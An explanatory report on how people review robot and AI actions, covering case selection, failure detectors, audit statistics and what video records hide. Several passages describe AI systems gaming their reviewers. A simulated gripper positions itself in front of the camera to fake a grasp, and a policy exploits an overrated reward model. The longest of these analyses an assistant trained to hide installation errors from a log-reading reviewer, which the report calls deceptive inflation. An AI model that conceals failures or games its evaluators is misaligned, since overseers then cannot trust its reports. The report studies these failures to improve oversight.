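# Human review of robot and AI actions in hard cases: how feedback programmes are designed and where they fail

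## How people come to review what machines do

Organisations that build robots and AI agents ask people to judge what the machines did. One person watches a video of a robot arm clearing a table and marks the attempt a success or a failure. Another reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. A third uses a video link to take control of a delivery robot stuck at a kerb. The organisations use these judgements and actions to train the machine, rank it against others, or decide whether it can be used outside the laboratory.

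People do this work because software often can't. A program can check a sum or run the tests on a piece of code, but no equally simple check can tell whether a robot has put a mug on a rack properly. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, gives several reasons. Sensors show the scene imperfectly, and every test takes time on a real robot. One wrong movement can break something before the task is over, and two successful attempts may differ in care and safety. Human verdicts are slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent, but the survey still rates them as the labels closest to the intended task.

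The vocabulary is unsettled. In this report, a *policy* is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A *rollout* is one complete recorded attempt by a policy at a task. A *reviewer* is anyone who judges, criticises or corrects a machine's action; researchers also use the terms evaluator, annotator, rater and labeller. The *review loop* is the cycle in which an organisation records machine actions, chooses some of them, has people judge or correct them, and then changes the machine or makes a decision about it.

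### The five stages of the loop

Take a robot arm in a test kitchen with a single instruction, to put the mug on the rack. Over a few weeks an old and a new version of its policy make 2,000 attempts each. (The figures for this arm are invented for illustration.)

A review starts from the record that the arm's computer saves, which contains the video, the joint angles, the state of the gripper, the instruction and the version of the policy. This record shows what happened but seldom why. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Telling which requires evidence from the separate components.

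Next, the engineers select which videos to have reviewed, because one person would need more than 44 hours to watch all 4,000 attempts once at 40 seconds each. They pick 300, some at random and some because the gripper's sensors registered a slip. Reviewers will miss any fault that occurs only in the other 3,700.

Then people judge. Wan and colleagues sort the requests that researchers make of reviewers into four kinds:

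- to compare two rollouts and name the better one, which is a *pairwise comparison*;
- to score a single rollout, sometimes moment by moment, by drawing a curve of the robot's progress along the timeline of the video;
- to watch the robot live and take over when it is about to go wrong, which yields a *correction*, human input that shows the machine what it should have done instead;
- to check a synthetic rollout, which a simulator or a video-generating network produces in place of a real attempt, and say whether the real attempt would have ended the same way.

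The programme then combines the reviewers' answers. If three reviewers watch each mug video and two call it a success, the result under a majority rule is "success", the same as if all three had agreed. For pairwise comparisons, the usual method gives each policy the rating that best fits its wins and losses, much like a chess rating.

Finally, somebody acts on the result. The engineers might retrain the policy, publish its success rate, hold the new version back or fit a better gripper. A verdict changes nothing about the arm until they act. Gao and colleagues distinguish running a policy from training it. While the arm runs, new camera images change its next movement but not the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). New weights need validation before release, and releasing them does not by itself put them on a robot. Once the new version is running, it produces new rollouts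 with their own mistakes, and the process begins again.

### Training, measuring and deciding

An organisation can use the same verdict to train the policy, to measure it, and to decide whether to release or repair it. A reviewer's error does different harm in each case.

Suppose the camera angle makes a mug balanced on the rack's edge look properly seated, so reviewers pass it. The old policy seats 80% of its mugs and balances 2% on the edge, while the new one seats 76% and balances 10%. Reviewers therefore pass 82% of the old policy's mugs and 86% of the new one's, which gives the new policy a higher score even though it seats fewer mugs.

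If the engineers only wanted a measurement, the error produces a wrong ranking. That may mislead a buyer or a research group, but it doesn't make the arm any worse, and anyone who kept the videos can have them judged again. In training, the error compounds because the policy is rewarded for balancing mugs. Further training reinforces whatever is rewarded, so if balancing mugs is easier than seating them, the next version will do more of it.

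A release decision depends on rare events that barely change the success rate. If the new policy sweeps a mug off the counter once in 1,000 attempts, its 2,000 rollouts will contain about two such accidents. Missing both would change the measured success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody comparing policies would notice. Yet the decision on whether the arm may work beside children could depend entirely on those two videos. Wrongly passing a policy is also a more serious error than wrongly failing one, because it can hurt somebody rather than just delay the makers by some weeks.

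Random slips matter less than shared ones, at least for the first two uses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on real people's choices and, separately, on error-free choices that a computer made from the task's true score. Depending on the task, the human choices were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the computer's. In measurement, random slips average out over more trials. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboColosseum*, a benchmark built on thousands of physical robot trials, that about 1,000 comparisons of randomly paired policies gave roughly 90% agreement with the ranking from their full data. When they chose the most informative pairings, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough. But the full ranking was made from the same kind of judgment, so an error that all the reviewers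 share, like the one about the balanced mug, would make the ranking wrong without making it less stable.

### How a reward model turns opinions into training

Training on human judgment usually relies on *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that gets higher rewards. The most direct method is for a person to give the reward after every attempt. In an experiment for *RoboReward* (2026), a person did this for a real robot arm, and its success rate rose from 5% to 75% on a pick-and-place task and from 10% to 90% on opening a drawer. But someone has to watch every attempt, and reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of attempts.

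A *reward model* takes over that job. Developers train this network on human judgments to predict how a person would rate an action. With a reward model in the person's place, the same arm reached 50% and 80%. Two tasks on one arm are too few to show how large the gap usually is, but they give an idea of how much performance can drop.

Christiano and colleagues worked out the version that most later projects follow. Their reviewers saw two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and chose the left one, the right one, a tie or "can't tell". The reward model gives every moment of behaviour a number and adds the numbers up over each clip. If the totals are A and B, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

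e^A / (e^A + e^B).

If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices people made, so the network learns what clips are worth only from those choices.

To allow for reviewers' mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer 10% of questions at random. This caps the predicted probability that a reviewer will choose a given option at 95%, even when it is much better than the alternative. Without the cap, a careless click on an obvious pair would count as nearly impossible, and the fitted rewards would have to change a lot to fit it.

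The policy then trains against the reward model as if its numbers were the real score. While the policy acts, people compare clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model updates to fit their answers. With 700 comparisons, this nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Most reviewers were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per question and saw less than 1% of what the policy did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

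People have to keep reviewing throughout training, however. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes what happened when the human comparisons stopped early in training. The policy reached situations that no reviewer had judged, and the reward model overestimated the reward there. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth forever without winning the point. A different failure occurred in a simulated grasping task, where the policy learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

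### From online games to real robots

Researchers had earlier collected examples of robot behaviour from strangers on the internet. MIT Media Lab's *Crowd-Sourcing* page describes Mars Escape, an online game in which two players, an astronaut and a robot, had to gather items before the oxygen ran out. Only the robot could touch a toxic canister, and one lock-box opened only when both stood in the same place. The researchers used recordings of hundreds of pairs to develop the behaviour of a real robot, which then played the game with visitors to the Boston Museum of Science. *Crowdsourcing Human-Robot Interaction*, by Breazeal, DePalma and colleagues, reports that visitors rated it about the same as a robot secretly controlled by a human on several important measures. The online players showed the robot what to do but never judged a robot's actions.

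In 2013, Sonia Chernova's group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts opened RobotsFor.Me, a website where visitors could control a physical robot. Popular Science's *Robots Need Your Brain Power To Get Smarter* describes a game in which visitors scored points for each object they helped the robot pick up in ten minutes. They had no training and didn't know that the robot cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Toris (2013), in *Bringing Human-Robot Interaction Studies Online via the Robot Management System*, the thesis behind the site's software, compared people beside the robot, people in another room and people at home on the web, and found little statistical difference in how they used it. This is encouraging for operating robots remotely, but it doesn't directly show whether people can judge a robot's actions remotely. Chernova told the magazine that robots that were 90%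 autonomous were already within reach, and that the remaining 10% was the problem. She also imagined a call centre where untrained staff would free stuck robots, with each rescue making the robot more autonomous.

After 2017 the reward model spread fastest in language models, because a chatbot's answer costs almost nothing to produce and a reviewer can read it anywhere. OpenAI used comparisons between answers to train a summariser and then InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic have used human feedback for Gemini and Claude.

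Real robots were slower to follow because, unlike simulated ones, they cannot practise faster than real time, and the backflip took about 70 hours of practice. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, get round this by reusing recorded attempts, called rollouts. A reward model scores every stored rollout, the policy learns to reproduce each rollout given its score, and at run time the operator specifies a high score. The new policy then makes new attempts, people compare those, and both networks train again. In a task where the arm moves toast onto a plate with a spatula, reviewers made more than 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs of rollouts, about five per pair, because they compared each pair on several qualities.

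### Who the reviewers are

The reviewers are often the researchers themselves. The people who judged the backflip also wrote the paper, which is convenient, but such judges know what they hope to see. Academic networks spread the work out. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) used reviewers at seven institutions who did not know which policies they were comparing. Nguyen and colleagues argue that networks of students and volunteers are hard to sustain, because robots need maintenance and the students have their own research. Nguyen's team hired up to 30 full-time operators, who run the trials, reset the scene and assess the rollouts. The operators produced 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories.

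Other organisations get their reviewers from outside suppliers. One supplier is Prolific, which provides paid participants for studies. Its sales page, *The human feedback layer for physical AI*, shows what customers can buy but not how good the judgments are. Prolific offers side-by-side comparisons of robot videos, ratings of safety and naturalness, and specialists such as functional-safety engineers to review edge cases, which are situations so rare, uncertain, dangerous or contested that ordinary testing reveals little about them.

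Remote operators review robots' actions as part of operating them. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius, a system in which an operator takes over a working robot arm at difficult moments, and recordings of these takeovers are used in the next round of training. Ordinary users also review machines, for example on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models.

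People paid to film themselves doing chores do a different job from reviewers, although the same company may recruit both. Prolific sells the services of participants who record and upload video for training, and of participants who compare what robots did. Someone filming the washing-up supplies an example of human behaviour before there is any machine action to judge. Their mistakes add bad examples to the training data, whereas a reviewer's mistakes misjudge what a machine did. An operator who takes over a robot does some of both, judging that the policy is about to fail and then showing the movement it should have made.

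## What counts as an edge case and how cases are chosen for review

Edge cases can be rare, uncertain, dangerous or contested. These categories often overlap, but a method that is good at finding one kind of case may never find another.

A robot arm that puts mugs on a rack can encounter each kind of case separately. A mug with two handles has come up only once in 4,000 attempts, but the arm grips the nearer handle and seats the mug without trouble, so the case is rare but not uncertain or dangerous. A mug with its handle turned away from the camera comes up every day. The policy is split between gripping the rim and gripping the hidden handle, and either grip would work, so the case is uncertain without being rare or dangerous.

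Now suppose the arm confidently swings every mug out over the edge of the counter, at the height of a child's head. This action is common and dangerous, and anyone who saw the video would object. Finally, some households stand mugs upright on the rack and others turn them over to drain. If the arm confidently stands every mug upright, the action is common and harmless, but reviewers will still disagree about how to mark it. Extra labels don't settle that disagreement, yet methods for picking informative cases often assume a single true answer, as Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*.

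Published work mixes these meanings too. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present 4,021 clips of unusual driving from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. To show that the clips were rarer than those in other collections, they had an AI model score each scene's rarity from 0 to 100. Their instructions defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, so a dangerous scene could get a high score even if such scenes were common.

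### How a case reaches a reviewer

A robot can call a person for help when its uncertainty passes a threshold. Its software computes some measure of uncertainty, such as how much the proposed movements differ when the policy generates them several times. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticises fixed thresholds because they don't adapt as training changes the policy. The learning agent in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) waits until an attempt ends, then sends human trainers only the moments of greatest uncertainty.

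Confident errors never trigger a request for help, and they may be common. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on, and found 133 pairs of instruction and model that failed. In about half of these, the model misread the instruction. Told to take the middle bowl of a row, for example, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. In nearly a quarter, it took the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk. One person did all the labelling. Nobody measured the models' confidence, so these aren't counts of confident errors, but a model may reach smoothly for the wrong bowl without registering any uncertainty. Requests that do reach a person can also fail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), when a Waymo car asked a remote worker about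 a school bus, the worker gave the wrong answer.

People can also step in without being asked, which catches errors the robot makes confidently. But somebody has to watch constantly, which is hard across a fleet of robots. The watcher can't catch anything that happens off camera or too fast to stop, and a near miss that ends well may leave no record because nobody took over. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of progress because it falls both when the robot improves and when the watcher stops paying attention. Gao and colleagues add that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can make the robot less safe.

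Complaints come from people outside the programme. In September 2025 a media report showed a driverless Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists that media report as the only incident and no reports from the manufacturer. The cars might slow or stop for a bus and then drive on (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 23 illegal passes with cameras on its buses, and Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after Waymo had recalled 3,000 vehicles to update their software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School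 Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

Waymo's own software may also have detected these events, even though outsiders reported them. But the reports show how much complaints depend on luck, because the buses happened to carry cameras. Complaints miss whatever happens without a witness, or in front of one who doesn't know the rule. They also give the number of failures without the number of attempts. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says that its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. The roughly two dozen violations in the same article come from Austin alone, so dividing them by the national number of encounters would leave out violations elsewhere and understate the failure rate.

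Automatic detectors can search far more material than people can. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an AI model called the Critic, which scans records of driverless trips and flags poor driving. The company generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the driving software on them. It then tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases it only after a safety review. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company also learns of events through feedback from riders and communities, and human engineers concentrate on the most complex edge cases.

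Neither post gives the share of bad driving that the Critic misses. Waymo builds the Critic, the simulator and the driving software on the same underlying model. An error in that model could therefore cause the Critic to miss a fault both when it searches the records and when it checks the repair.

Xu and colleagues report numbers for one automated search, which looked for unusual scenes rather than bad driving. Rules and AI models searched 6,391,012 miles of driving records for scenes such as a cyclist losing control nearby, an animal on the road or a uniformed person directing traffic. They selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed that material and kept 30% of it, or 0.03% of the original, so the search was wrong about most of what it selected. Estimating how many unusual scenes it missed would require checking a random sample of the 6.38 million miles it discarded. The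 rules use automatic labels of objects and their movements, so an animal that the labelling software failed to detect might never match the rule for animals.

A random audit of rollouts can find faults that nobody thought to look for, including confident errors that no detector flags and no witness reports. Its weakness is that nearly all the rollouts it selects will be ordinary.

All of these routes choose among existing rollouts, so if the arm has never encountered a glass mug, somebody has to put one in front of it before there is a case to review. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) let people describe block-handling tasks in plain language, and software turned these descriptions into simulated tests. The tests exposed failures that a fixed benchmark had not shown. The variety of tasks depended more on how many people contributed than on how many tasks they wrote, which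 is a good reason to ask outsiders for test cases as well as verdicts.

### Failure detectors that watch the robot

Much of the current research on choosing robot cases concerns runtime failure detectors. These programs monitor an attempt in progress and raise an alarm, ideally early enough for the robot to stop or a person to take over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes four families of detectors. The first flags scenes or behaviour unlike those in successful attempts. The second measures how uncertain the policy's actions are. The third consists of classifiers trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures. The fourth checks for failure by prompting a general AI model that reads images and text.

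Many designs combine several signals. Sentinel, a detector in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), looks for erratic changes in the planned actions and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. The second check can catch a robot that is stuck even though its planned actions are steady. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that a simpler combination of two numbers is enough, one for the consistency of the planned actions over time and one for their size.

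Researchers usually score a detector by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Liu and colleagues built a detector to catch failures before they happen, because an attempt can appear normal until the robot makes the movement that ruins it. One network estimates the risk from the current camera image. A second predicts a compressed representation of the scene after the proposed movements and estimates the risk from that. Either network can raise the alarm. On a real arm, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. Two detectors that relied on the policy's own uncertainty scored between 0.52 and 0.72 on the same recordings. These results are poor support for reviewing only the cases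 where the robot is uncertain enough to request help.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) measures the robot's progress instead of its uncertainty. A reward model uses the video and the instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. One rule fires if the last 75 estimates fall almost steadily and by at least 0.05, as they might when the arm drops a mug. Another fires if the last 225 estimates show no upward trend, as when the gripper keeps missing the handle. Neither rule requires information about the policy, so both can stay the same when the policy changes.

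On four simulated tasks, with 150 test rollouts each, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, but higher accuracy meant later alarms. The average alarm came about a fifth of the way through the time limit at a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and between 30% and 45% of the way through at 0.95.

Li and colleagues then used the rules to choose cases for correction on a real arm. Whenever a rule was triggered, a person took over and finished the task, and the researchers retrained the policy on what the person did. After two rounds, the success rate rose from 65% to 80% for stacking blocks and from 20% to 40% for putting a marker in a cup. It also rose on the other two tasks. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so one attempt changes the rate by five percentage points and small differences between methods mean little. The clearer finding is that two rival methods, one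 based on the policy's uncertainty and the other on unfamiliarity and estimated risk, often triggered requests for help during attempts that were going well.

The progress rules trigger a request for help only after something has started to go wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their use where the risk is high or recovery is difficult. A robot can also complete a task dangerously. Both teams tested their detectors on whether the robot completed the task, so an arm that swung a mug over a child's head before putting it down correctly would count as a success.

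### What a detector finds and what it misses

Suppose the arm now works in many kitchens and makes 100,000 attempts, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

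At 40 seconds per video, reviewers can get through the flagged cases in about 23 hours, whereas all 100,000 videos would take more than 1,100. But only one flagged case in 26 is dangerous, so a reviewer who passed every flagged video without watching it would be right 96% of the time.

The other 20 dangerous rollouts are among the 97,922 that nobody has seen. A random audit of 1,000 of these would find an average of 0.2 dangerous cases, with a less than one in five chance of finding any. The audit would have to cover about 13,600 rollouts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The missed cases probably also have something in common, such as a glass mug that the camera barely picks up. If so, retraining the arm on the 80 cases that reviewers did see may not help with the other 20.

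Making the detector more sensitive would find some of the dangerous rollouts it missed. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95 of the dangerous rollouts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Reviewers then get 10,085 cases, and the 8,007 extra reviews find 15 more dangerous rollouts, or one per 534 reviews. A random audit of the rollouts that were originally unflagged finds one per 4,896 reviews. Extra review hours are therefore better used on borderline cases if the aim is to find dangers that the detector can partly recognise. The random audit is still necessary because without it nobody would know that the detector had originally missed 20 dangerous rollouts.

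Laboratory results can make this problem look easier than it is. The invented detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.89, while the one Liu and colleagues built averaged 0.80 on the three real tasks. The policy in their cube-picking test failed half the time. At that rate, a detector that is right about 80% of failures and 80% of successes would be correct in four out of five alarms. In the kitchens, where one attempt in 1,000 is dangerous, the same detector would flag 20,060 rollouts to find 80 dangerous ones. Only about one alarm in 250 would be correct, because harmless rollouts would be far more common.

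### How much a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers watch 1,000 randomly chosen rollouts and find nothing dangerous. The true rate of danger could still be well above zero. If each rollout has a probability p of being dangerous, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no danger in n of them is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

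For 1,000 clean reviews the bound is 3 in 1,000. If those reviews came from the 97,922 unflagged rollouts, the result would be compatible with as many as 290 missed dangers, when the real number is 20. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the programme needs 30,000 clean reviews, because 3/n must be no more than 1/10,000. At 40 seconds each, those reviews take about 333 hours. If one of them finds a failure, the programme can't make the claim until it has completed about 47,000 reviews in total with no second failure.

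Even 30,000 reviews may be weaker evidence than they seem. Thirty thousand attempts with the same mug in the same kitchen provide little evidence about other kitchens. A new version of the policy needs its own trials unless there is reason to think its rare failures haven't changed. The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every failure they are shown. If they notice only 80%, the required number of reviews rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

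### Recovering the overall rate from a biased sample

Reviewers who see mostly flagged cases get a distorted picture of how often the robot fails. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,078 flagged rollouts are failed placements, where the mug ends up off the rack, and the audit of 1,000 unflagged rollouts finds 35 more failed placements. Pooling all 3,078 reviews gives a failure rate of 50%, which is far too high.

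The remedy is to count each reviewed rollout as many times as the number of rollouts it represents. That number is one divided by its chance of selection. With N rollouts in all, the estimate is

failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of y/q over the reviewed rollouts,

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and q is the chance that the programme would select that rollout. Every flagged rollout goes to a reviewer, so its q is 1 and it counts once. An unflagged rollout had a chance of 1,000 in 97,922 and counts about 98 times. The estimate is therefore 1,500 + 35 × 98 = 4,930 failures in 100,000 rollouts, or 4.9%, give or take about one percentage point.

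Weighting works less well for very rare events. If the audit finds no dangerous rollouts, the estimated total is 80, and if it finds one, the total jumps to 178. The estimates would average out to the correct 100 over many audits, but no single audit could produce that total.

A programme can also give each case its own chance of selection. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a scheme in which a case is typically more likely to go to a human labeller if the model is uncertain about it, with the chances set to keep the expected cost within a budget. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses one AI model to estimate the probability that another has mislabelled an item, then draws items for human review according to those estimates. Both papers concern data labelling, but the same approach would work for robot rollouts as long as every rollout has some chance of selection and the programme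 records that chance.

Reviewing only the most uncertain moments breaks that condition, because confident errors then have no chance of being selected and weighting can't correct for their absence. Complaints can't be weighted reliably either, because nobody knows how likely a given event was to produce one.

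## What a reviewer can and cannot see

Choosing the right rollout for review doesn't help if the recording doesn't show the fault. Most reviewers judge a record of an action, often a short video from one camera, and fill the gaps with what they expect the robot did.

### What the record leaves out

A reviewer watching a 40-second clip of the robot arm putting a mug on the rack can't see how hard it grips, because video doesn't record force. A gentle grip can look identical to one that nearly cracks the handle. Video also flattens depth, so two points on the same line of sight land on the same spot in the image, and a mug held just above the rack may appear to be standing on it. The gripper often covers the mug at the moment of release, when the attempt succeeds or fails.

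Clips also leave out what happened before they start. If the arm chipped the mug on the tap ten seconds earlier, a reviewer who sees only the placement will pass it. The video doesn't show what the robot sensed either, so a reviewer who has to say what the arm should have done can't tell a bad position estimate from a bad movement. Sometimes the reviewer sees something the robot didn't, such as a child outside the view of the arm's cameras, and blames the policy for ignoring her.

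People who review software agents can also lack information that the agent had. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the model read.

### The gripper in front of the camera

In the best-known failure of this kind, from 2017, a simulated robot held its gripper in front of the camera, which made it look to evaluators as if it had grasped an object. Researchers at OpenAI solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

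Christiano and colleagues used non-expert reviewers in their experiments, but expertise wouldn't have supplied the depth information missing from the clips. The robot could mislead reviewers without intending to, because they approved of clips in which the gripper lined up with the object, and training reinforced whatever they approved of. The misleading view was available in every attempt, so the policy could repeatedly earn undeserved reward.

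### What the reviewer believes happened

Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when people train a policy on incomplete records. In their model the reviewer sees a record o and forms a belief about the history s behind it, meaning a probability for each history that could have produced the record. The reviewer then values the record at the average over those histories:

perceived value of o = the sum of B(s | o) × G(s) over all histories s,

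where B(s | o) is the probability that the reviewer gives to history s after seeing o, and G(s) is what that history is really worth to the reviewer. To choose between two records, the reviewer follows the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, but with perceived values in place of true ones. An ordinary reward model therefore learns the perceived values, and training selects the policy whose records look best.

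The paper's main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the reviewer reads only the log. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also install CUDA with error messages switched off, in which case the log records a success but shows nothing if the installation fails. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the reviewer dislikes hidden failures.

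In one of the paper's experiments, the installation works half the time. The assistant's best policy is to try it and log any errors, which scores 11 points if the installation works and −4 if it fails, an average of 3.5. Trying it but hiding errors scores 11 or −5, an average of 3, and stopping after the drivers scores 1.

Now suppose the log contains nothing after the drivers. Either the assistant stopped, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −5. If the reviewer suspects a hidden failure with probability h, the perceived value of this log is

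(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

At a suspicion of 50%, a hidden failure scores −2, while a log with an error message scores −4. The assistant therefore gains two points by hiding a failed installation.

| What the assistant does after the drivers | True value | Perceived value at 50% suspicion | Perceived value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
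| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training selects the assistant that hides its errors when the reviewer's suspicion is 50%, but selects honest logging at 90%, because the reviewer then rates a silent log below an error message. The switch comes where 1 − 6h = −4, at a suspicion of five in six, or about 83%. Even a reviewer who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as an innocent explanation, which is 80% suspicion, would still train the assistant to hide its errors.

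The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra points lost for hiding a failure (1 in the example). If the reviewer minded hiding much more and r were 5, a suspicion above 50% would be enough. In the simulations, the trained assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The reviewer overestimates the trained policy by more than they overestimate the truly best policy, so the trained policy looks better. At 50% suspicion, the reviewer overestimates the error-hiding assistant by 1.5 points on average and values the honest one correctly.

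### Why suspicion is not enough

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious does not always solve the problem. In another of the paper's cases, the CUDA installation works only one time in ten. The assistant should stop after the drivers, for 1 point, because trying with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average. But a reviewer with 90% suspicion values the log of an assistant that stopped at −4.4. Training therefore selects an assistant that attempts an installation it will probably fail, because the reviewer rates a visible failure above a log that doesn't mention the installation.

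This is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to correct the reviewer's underestimate of it. A robot arm might do something similar by lifting each mug towards the camera after placing it, which takes time and risks a drop. Lowering the reviewer's suspicion doesn't help with the software assistant either, because hiding errors then looks best. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion makes ordinary training select the assistant that stops.

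Trust can also cause deceptive inflation. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the normal log reports only errors. If the log shows nothing for NumPy, either it installed successfully or the assistant never tried to install it. If the reviewer is 90% sure that an absence of errors means success, training selects an assistant that skips NumPy. If the reviewer is only 10% sure, training selects one that produces long, detailed logs, which the reviewer doesn't want to read. In both cases, the reviewer would prefer an assistant that installs NumPy and logs only errors, but training doesn't select it.

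Lang and colleagues consider cases where the same history always produces the same record. They prove that if ordinary training selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the reviewer, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a single reviewer with fixed values, who averages over possible histories without knowing which policy produced the record. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't reason like this, but expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. A perfectly rational reviewer who knew the policy exactly could judge it correctly on average without watching anything. Their experiments also used a simulated reviewer, so the results show how the incentive arises but not how often it misleads people. For evidence from real training, Lang and colleagues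 cite other work in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had limited time.

One remedy is to build the reviewer's belief into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had selected the wrong policy. It selected the right policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example at 50% suspicion. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not error messages are switched off, so the value of each version can't be inferred from the reviewer's choices, and the reward model may still favour hiding errors.

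The method also requires engineers to know what reviewers believe, which can differ from person to person. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. This guarantee holds only if the reviewers' choices would be enough to determine the values when the engineers knew those beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining a few reviews of the full record, which take more effort, with many reviews of the partial one. Another idea is to let reviewers question the AI system about what it did, but Lang and colleagues describe getting reliable answers as an unsolved problem.

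### How far careful reviewers agree

*RoboGaze* (2026) gives an idea of how much people can learn from video alone. It covers robot world models, networks that generate video of what a robot might do. Developers increasingly use these videos in place of recorded demonstrations and real test attempts. The benchmark contains 914 clips from five video generators. Each clip shows one camera view and lasts between 4.9 and 148.9 seconds.

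No robot performed the actions in these clips, so reviewers can judge only the video. They can see a hand pass through a cup, for example, but a clip without visible faults doesn't prove that a real robot could carry out the movement. Two trained reviewers independently marked the failures in every clip. The table gives their agreement on whether a clip contained any failure, measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The last column shows how closely they agreed on when a failure happened, calculated as the time both marked divided by the time either marked.

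| Length of clip | Clips | Agreement on whether there was a failure | Overlap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 619 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 15 to 40 seconds | 165 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 95 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Over 80 seconds | 35 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

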